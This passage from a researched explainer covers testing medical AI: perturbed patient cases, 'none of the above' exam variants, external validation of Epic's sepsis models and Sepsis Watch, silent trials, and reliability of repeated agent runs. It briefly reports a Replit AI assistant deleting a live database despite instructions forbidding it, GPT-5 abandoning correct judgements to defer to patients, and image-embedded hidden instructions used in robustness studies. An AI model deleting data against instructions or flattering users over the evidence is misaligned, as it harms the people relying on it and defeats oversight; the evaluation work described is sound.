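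*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, compared five newer models with ten doctors on versions of patient cases that changed the patient's gender or tone. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 4 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

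The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study the changes led to less care, while in the 2026 study the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, especially after the changes. A hospital therefore can't correct for the effect by making a chatbot a little more cautious, and has to test the model it intends to use.

Some models cope well with small errors in their input. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), typing errors left the average scores of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 almost unchanged on biomedical questions, while paraphrases raised some scores and lowered others. But even when the average is stable, individual answers can change. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that putting questions into everyday language had little effect on average but led to some wrong answers. In one exam question, the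 rewording had changed the name of a diagnostic test, which made it harder to match the question to the options, so the mistake was arguably the tester's as much as the model's.

### Changes that should alter the answer

Here the tester changes one important fact and leaves everything else alone. "The pain spreads to my left arm" becomes "the pain does not spread to my left arm". A paracetamol dose of 1 gram four times a day, the usual adult maximum, becomes 4 grams four times a day, a dangerous overdose. In a legal question, the tester can move the date of a claim past the filing deadline. The right answer comes from a written rule, such as the maximum dose on the label or the time limit in the statute. The system fails if its advice stays the same or changes in the wrong direction. Racharak et al. (2025) note in *Test It Before You Trust It* that CheckList exposed weaknesses in how commercial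 language programs handled negation.

A test like this would have revealed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme without anyone checking payslips. A tester could have paired the cleaner from the earlier example, who earned all her money before she claimed, with someone who earned the same amount evenly through the year and hid it. The scheme would have given both the same debt, though only the second person owed money.

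*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a stricter design. The researchers kept only the exam questions that a model had answered correctly, then altered them so that a different answer became correct. This separates a lack of robustness from a lack of knowledge. However, a model that guessed correctly the first time may fail the second time by chance, so the tester should also repeat the unaltered questions.

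### Replacing the right option with "none of the above"

One such change, now a common test of medical models, is to replace the right option with "None of the other answers". In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models got fewer of those 68 right after the change. DeepSeek-R1 lost the fewest, at 6 questions, and Llama-3.3-70B the most, at 26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25.

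Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, ran a similar test on 17 models, including GPT-5.2. The table shows selected results for MedQA questions.

| Model | Study | Right option present | "None" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | Guo and colleagues | 85.5% | 51.0% |
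| GPT-5.2 | Guo and colleagues | 90.5% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o but still lost more than 25 points. On harder cases from a medical journal, it chose "none of the above" only 51% of the time when that was the correct answer.

Bedi and colleagues see these falls as a sign that the models recognise familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may be partly true, but the altered question is also harder. A student can stop after recognising the right treatment, but must rule out every other option to choose "none". Still, doctors face the harder version every day, because they have no list of options that is guaranteed to include the right diagnosis.

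The results for GPT-5.2 may also overstate its weakness. The clinician in the earlier study rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions because "none" was not the right answer. Guo and colleagues describe no such check, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been defensible. Faulty questions can lower scores considerably. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the average accuracy of six models rose from 91.2% to 98.3% when the researchers kept only questions that all six judges had given the top mark for medical accuracy, though these questions may also have been easier. GPT-5.2 also had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Letting the 17 models write out their reasoning raised their average on the altered MedQA questions by 4 points.

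GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these studies, and more capable ones have since appeared. Whether they still fail is an open question. A buyer could partly answer it by testing them on about a hundred questions that a clinician has checked.

### Missing and malformed data

To test how a system handles missing or incorrect inputs, the tester deletes a blood pressure reading, enters a weight in pounds as kilograms, or gives the wrist program an ankle X-ray. A doctor should decide the right response beforehand. If a missing fact is irrelevant, the answer should stay the same. If it is essential, the system should ask for it or decline to answer, and a confident answer is a failure. A missing value should appear as it would in a real record, for example as "not documented".

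A model can also answer correctly when it shouldn't be able to. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises a study in which six leading models often answered correctly after the researchers had removed key information, such as the medical image. The models must have found clues elsewhere in the question, so their scores on the complete questions are weaker evidence that they can read images. *MedVH* instead tests whether a model points out the mistake when a question asks about a feature that isn't in the image.

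In 40 of Shen and colleagues' cases, the patient contradicted the medical findings, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 abandoned nine (27%) of the correct judgements it had made on versions without the contradiction, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. The researchers suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to the patient, but they did not test this. After extra training on medical texts, a small Qwen model's reversal rate rose from 27% to 50%. However, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max rarely changed their answers about which problem was most urgent (5%).

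Real cases also begin with most of the facts missing. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 cases that followed the stages of a doctor's work. Guo and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models that score at expert level on exams do poorly at differential diagnosis, the early step of listing what might be wrong.

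### Rare but dangerous cases

If a condition affects one patient in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 patients has about a 60% chance of containing none. The tester therefore has to look for such cases in incident reports, complaints and lists of emergencies that doctors must not miss. The tester can take the correct answer from the patient's confirmed diagnosis or, for invented cases, from a panel of specialists. A good test set also includes unusual inputs, such as a wrist with a metal plate from an earlier operation, or a child's wrist, where the growing part of the bone can look like a fracture.

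A single miss may be serious enough to stop a release, yet barely change average accuracy. A chatbot that told all five meningitis patients among 1,000 to stay at home would lose only half a percentage point. A better requirement is that the chatbot never gives that advice in a meningitis case, however the message is worded, even if it comes from a frightened parent and is full of typing errors. The tester should report results on these cases separately, because they were chosen for being difficult or dangerous and their failure rate is not the rate that ordinary patients will experience.

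### Subgroups

An average can hide a system's failures on one group of patients, just as it hid those at the wrist program's tenth clinic. If a chatbot is right for 96% of 950 native speakers and 60% of 50 people writing in a second language, its overall accuracy is 94.2%.

But 50 people are too few for a precise figure. With 30 answered correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. With 6 out of 10, the range would be 26% to 88%. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, GPT-5 answered 91 of 100 questions correctly in physical therapy and 79 of 100 in occupational therapy. The 12-point difference is probably real, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. The study also breaks the scores down by type of reasoning, and some of the groups are tiny. GPT-5 got two of four inductive questions right in speech-language pathology,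 but four questions provide almost no information about its ability.

Looking at many groups creates another problem. A tester who compares 20 groups at the usual 95% confidence level should expect about one to look different by chance. It helps to choose the groups before the test, collect extra cases from the small ones, and check any surprising result on new cases. (Hospitals are groups too, but testing on them requires their own data.)

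Varied inputs can make these comparisons more precise. If a tester changes only the patient's sex in a case where it is medically irrelevant, any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. Other changes can affect one group more than another. In the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, the models made about 7% more errors for female than for male patients after the researchers added extra spaces. Differences also appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed, so deleting a sensitive detail is not enough to ensure equal treatment.

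### Whether artificial changes resemble real use

Critics object that many of these tests contain inputs no patient or doctor would write. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 imitated plausible clinical use throughout. Of the 19 they considered implausible, 15 relied on deception, such as hidden instructions in an image. A system that fails such a test may still work well for honest users.

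The reviewers nevertheless want tests with both deceptive and realistic inputs, because deceptive inputs can reveal what might go wrong and realistic ones give a better idea of how often it will. They also classed one study as implausible because it swapped patients' genders, which seems too strict. Doctors don't ask chatbots to swap a patient's gender, but the chatbot receives only the finished text, which describes an ordinary patient.

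More troublingly, the rewording may change the medical meaning of a message. A language model wrote the changes of tone in both studies by Gourabathina and colleagues, and a more dramatic message may suggest a sicker patient. To address this, the 2026 study repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The doctors' accuracy changed by less than one point, but comparing them with the models is unfair, because the researchers had already excluded the cases where the doctors' majority advice changed. Even so, a change in medical meaning does not easily explain the models' losses. The best test would use real patients describing the same problem in their own words, which costs more than asking a language model.

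The way a case is presented also affects doctors' advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians changed their advice about self-care and tests much more often than the models did when the same case came as a summary or a conversation. Summaries led to over 30% more recommendations to manage at home. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is less consistent than its staff should therefore test both on the same versions of each case.

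## Testing in new places and on new populations

Testers can easily simulate typing errors in a message or a darker X-ray. Simulating another hospital is much harder, because hospitals differ in many ways at once and nobody has a full list of the differences. To find out how a program works at a new hospital, someone has to run it on that hospital's own patients.

Developers usually train the program on most of their patient data and test it on a random share they set aside, often a tenth or a fifth. This catches a program that has only memorised its examples. But the test patients come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training patients, so a good result shows only that the program will work on more patients like them.

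**External validation** means testing the finished program on data from places or periods that played no part in building it. It can reveal the effects of **distribution shift**, which is a difference between the data behind a system and the data it meets in use. (Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after release.)

### How one hospital differs from another

Hospitals differ most obviously in their patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. At the same threshold, the model raised false alarms for under 1% of non-septic patients younger than 34, but for 32% of those older than 69. Its AUROC was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one. A hospital in a retirement town would therefore get far more false alarms than one beside a university with the same software.

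Equipment and recording habits also differ between hospitals. One emergency department may take a blood count from nearly everybody on arrival, while another waits for a doctor to ask for it, so a program that relies on the result will be missing it for some patients. If doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, a program can learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign, but that sign is no longer useful at a hospital that tests everyone. Hospitals may also define the disease differently. Dutta and colleagues found that changing the definition can shift the results considerably, even within one health system.

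The right remedy depends on what has changed. If the disease is rarer but looks the same, only the positive predictive value falls, as it did for the wrist program. If a new scanner raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking holds and a new threshold will fix the problem. But if a clue no longer accompanies the disease, the ranking gets worse and no new threshold can fix it. The hospital then needs to retrain the program or find another.

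### Clues that only work in one place

In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

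Part of the explanation is that knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from the NIH. The AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in almost three quarters of the pairs the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where the source of the image doesn't help, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

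The researchers then tested whether a network could identify the hospital from an image. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. It could use the metal token that technicians put in the corner to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough on their own, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Another network perfectly distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

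Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the clue. They drew groups of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would choose the second network, which was probably the worse choice for any other hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Performance does not always fall at a new hospital, since networks trained at just one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on their own hospital's patients.

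Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found the same problem in newer networks. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and Spain, and tested each on the other three. Networks could again identify the source of an image almost perfectly. The network that did best on the Spanish images had an AUROC of 0.944 on those images, 0.646 on the Stanford images and 0.578 on the Boston images.

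Each network's thresholds were also kept the same when it was moved, as they might be if a hospital installed a program and changed nothing. One network trained at Stanford had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79% there. In Boston its sensitivity rose to 90%, but its specificity fell to 32%, so it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the negative images. Anyone who checked only for missed cases would have thought that the network had improved.

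These results probably exaggerate the differences between hospitals. The publishers of the four collections shrank and adjusted the images in different ways before releasing them, and two radiologists who checked a sample disagreed with many of the labels. A few networks even scored higher on collections they weren't trained on. One trained at Stanford scored 0.816 on Stanford's images and 0.880 on the Spanish images.

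### Epic's first sepsis model

By 2021, more than half of American hospitals were using Epic's record software. The company built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

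In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model's AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts would have been most useful for septic patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model found only 183 of them.

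Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap with Epic's figures partly to how the company defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that antibiotics were among the first version's inputs. Like the metal token, an antibiotic order can point to the diagnosis even if the program hasn't detected the disease itself.

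Singh accused Epic of choosing a definition that matters little to patients, not of making a mistake in its calculations. The Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition, so the fall to 0.63 doesn't measure the effect of either change alone.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

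A higher base rate alone cannot lower the AUROC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, which seems plausible, since a cancer patient may have a fever and abnormal blood counts for other reasons. But the three factors tend to occur together, so nobody can separate their effects with only nine hospitals.

The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. However, those hospitals have less sepsis to detect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each hospital, which imply that the two with the lowest AUROCs accounted for 41% of the encounters but 59% of the sepsis cases.

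### Epic's other models, and its reply

Patel and colleagues looked for every published external test of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the pooled results with Epic's own figures.

| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
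| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so a developer's figures are not always too high. The sepsis model's average of 0.65 comes from only three studies, the two described above and another from Michigan, so it adds little to them. The average also doesn't help a hospital much, because nearly all the variation around it comes from real differences between sites, and the hospital might get 0.54 or 0.72.

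TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and that customers can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients. This is true, and the newer model should be tested separately. But Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old model, while 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

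### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Version 1 added up weighted factors, while version 2 combines many small decision trees. Each customer can retrain version 2 on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025: the University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), both large university hospitals; Emory, in Georgia, with six academic and community hospitals; and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients. All four had retrained the model before using it.

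To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose a threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
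| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Singh and Andrew Wong had both worked on the 2021 study that criticised version 1, which makes the favourable comparison more convincing. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

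The thresholds vary widely, with Michigan's at 14 and Emory's at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, while Michigan's threshold would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms. Even after retraining at each site, a score of 30 does not mean the same thing at Emory as at Michigan.

Wong and colleagues think the model recognises sepsis better in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it on a ward. The two university hospitals had fewer cases of sepsis present on arrival and lower AUROCs. This fits the results from the nine hospitals, but four sites provide even less evidence than nine.

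Epic's instructions also make the published sensitivity higher than a hospital might see in practice. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so doctors had probably already suspected it in many of these patients, and the harm may be smaller than those figures suggest.

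### Why a better model still raises false alarms

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, yet about four in five alerts there were wrong. Of 1,000 patients there, about 18 develop sepsis, and the model flags 11. It also flags 4% of the 982 others, or about 39. Staff therefore have to check around 50 patients to find 11 with sepsis, and the model misses the other 7 cases.

Although OHSU had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, its positive predictive value was higher because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If MetroHealth's model kept the same sensitivity and specificity at OHSU's base rate, about half of its alerts would be correct. To reach that share with its own patients, MetroHealth would have to cut the proportion of patients without sepsis that it flags from 4% to about 1.1%.

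A buyer who compares two hospitals by AUROC alone could therefore expect fewer false alarms at the hospital that would have more. The calculation above also counts each patient only once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models work well in new settings. Duke University in North Carolina trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. Its developers' paper, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, warned that lessons from a single centre might not apply in other settings.

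In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments, two in hospitals and two freestanding, of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Without retraining for Ohio, the model had an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960, at least as good as the 0.88 in the original test at Duke, even though the data came from 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

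The researchers credit the result to Duke's varied patients, about 30% of whom were Black, and report similar results for Black and white patients in Ohio. Two other explanations are at least as likely. The researchers used Duke's definition of sepsis, and they tested only patients who came through an emergency department, for whom Epic's model also seems to work best. The 0.96 therefore can't be fairly compared with the 0.63 from Michigan. Several of the researchers also work at Duke, so the evaluation was not fully independent, even though it used external data.

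False alarms were as common as with Epic's second version. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a positive predictive value between 16% and 24% at a sensitivity of 60%. The department with the highest AUROC had the lowest positive predictive value.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test a model on its own patients without putting them at risk by running a **silent trial**. The model runs on live data and stores its scores, but the staff treating the patients don't see them. Evaluators later compare the scores with what happened. Tuttle and colleagues used 11 weeks of such scores.

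Testing a program on live data can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, an old record may list a blood sample at 2 p.m. even though the result did not reach the computer until 4 p.m. A test on that record could then count a warning that the program could not have given in time.

Keeping the scores hidden also prevents them from influencing the outcomes used to check them. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study were already using the alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Some false alarms could therefore have been counted as correct. The researchers found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

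The trial has to last until there are enough cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. At the base rate of 3.3% in Tuttle and colleagues' study, that means about 11,200 encounters. The three hospitals in that study would have that many in four weeks, but a small hospital with 200 encounters a week would need more than a year. If the small hospital measured sensitivity only to within 10 points, it could finish in about 14 weeks.

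### From the trial to a decision

If the hospital plans to retrain the model, it should do so before the silent trial and run the trial on later patients. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining version 2, according to Patel and colleagues, which is more than three years of records for the small hospital. It is unclear whether retraining is worth the effort. Wong and colleagues could not tell because all four of their sites had retrained the model. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version without local retraining, and its AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay falls within the range of those four sites. A hospital could find out whether retraining helps by running both versions on the same patients in a silent trial.

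The hospital next has to set the model's threshold. Patel and colleagues give the example of Epic's model for predicting death within a year, where a threshold of 45 caught 63% of the deaths among patients with advanced cancer at Stanford, but only 23% among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern United States. A hospital can choose a threshold for itself by using its trial data to work out how many alerts each one would produce, and asking the staff how many they can handle. At the largest department in Ohio, a low threshold for Sepsis Watch would have found nearly every case but sent 147 alerts a day, only 2% of them correct. A higher threshold would have found 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, 20% of them correct. Valan and colleagues want front-line clinicians to help test the model in a silent trial, and the hospital to set the threshold afterwards.

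The hospital can then compare the results with the requirement it wrote beforehand and decide whether to use the model. If the results on the wards are poor, it may use the model only in the emergency department. A good result still doesn't show that patients will benefit, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Valan and colleagues measured whether fewer people died.

### Who pays for local tests

Hospitals currently pay for most local testing of AI systems. Patel and colleagues advise health systems to budget for local validation and continued monitoring, and Valan and colleagues note that retraining requires extra staff, expertise and computing power. Universities can afford this and publish the results, which is why their names recur in these studies. A small rural hospital may have nobody who can do the analysis, so it is likely to accept the seller's figures and thresholds.

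Hospitals can organise this testing more cheaply. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each ran the same analysis on their own records and pooled the results without exchanging patient data. A seller could supply such an analysis with its software and let each customer run a silent trial before payments begin. This would divide the cost reasonably, since the seller earns money from every installation, as long as the hospital keeps the data and decides whether to use the software. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for openly published models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

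## Testing repeated runs and long tasks

Epic's sepsis model is a fixed set of decision trees, so it should give the same score whenever it receives the same data. But a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and an AI agent may take different actions when given the same task. A tester who runs each task once therefore learns only what happened on that run.

### Why the same request can get different answers

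A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request should always produce the same text.

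In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A language model adds enormous quantities of numbers on chips that do many calculations at once. Rabanser and colleagues list several causes of variation at temperature zero, including how many other users' requests the server is handling. These tiny differences can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. Each token depends on those before it, so the rest of the answer may then differ too.

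This may only change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts through tools, for example by searching the web, changing a booking or sending money. One different token can lead to a different search, which returns a different page, and the agent's next action depends on that page. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two. Customers in the same situation would then get different decisions, and the airline might be legally liable.

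### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success each time it runs a task, and the runs are independent. The chance that all five runs succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Researchers call the first measure pass^k and the second pass@k, where k is the number of runs.

| Success per run | At least one of five | All five |
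|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

Which column matters depends on whether someone can pick out the good result before it takes effect. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so one success is enough. An airline's refund agent has to get every run right, because each one moves real money. If a seller quotes the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, that figure is useful to the programmer but very misleading for the airline.

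The 59% figure also applies only if every task is equally hard for the agent, but agents almost always succeed on some tasks and almost never on others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had instead had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

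Multiplying the average success rate by itself therefore tends to make an agent look less consistent than it is. A buyer who knows which third of the tasks the agent always completes can use it for only those tasks, but identifying them requires repeated runs.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 49% chance (0.99⁷⁰) of getting every step right in a 70-step task. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.85% of the time.

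This calculation assumes that nobody repairs an error, but real agents repair some of theirs. An agent can repeat a failed search, and a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and correct the mistake. If the agent in the example repaired half of its errors, it would complete 70% of the tasks, and if it repaired nine in ten, 93%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

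The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. But an agent that misunderstands a request at the start may get every later step wrong, then do the next task perfectly. If an agent completes 99 out of 100 tasks without a mistake and gets all 70 steps wrong in the remaining one, it still averages 99% per step, but its success rate is 99% instead of the 49% expected from independent errors.

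Some errors do more damage than the calculation allows for. If an agent copies a wrong booking number, it may then change the wrong passenger's flight, charge the wrong card and email the wrong person. Other errors can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The 49% figure illustrates why small error rates matter in long tasks, but it is a poor estimate of how any particular agent will perform, so a tester has to run the whole task several times.

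### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used twelve measures to cover the four parts of reliability described earlier.

| Part | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
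| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks that succeed, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rule, and how serious the violations are in the rest |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

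The tests used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. A program plays a customer who wants to change or cancel a booking, and the agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.

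Each agent did every task five times with the original instructions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made tools fail or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the agent's actions for rule violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent.

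### The consistency score

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. With five runs, a task can get only three different scores.

| Successes out of five | p | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent's score is its average over all tasks. If its five runs agree on 80% of tasks, and one run differs from the other four on the remaining 20%, the agent scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.87. The highest score on the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the researchers publish their results, is also 0.87.

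A buyer should always read the score for consistent outcomes alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents.

The paper's preprint had a mistake in this formula. The formula compared the variation in an agent's results with the maximum possible at that success rate, but it overestimated the variation by 25% when there were five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the formula turned into zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently pointed out the error. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in *New Paper*, a newsletter post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint. They range from 0.55 to 0.87 on the corrected leaderboard, though Princeton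 also added newer models and fixed other faults in the meantime.

### What the tests found

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks. On GAIA there was hardly any gain, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

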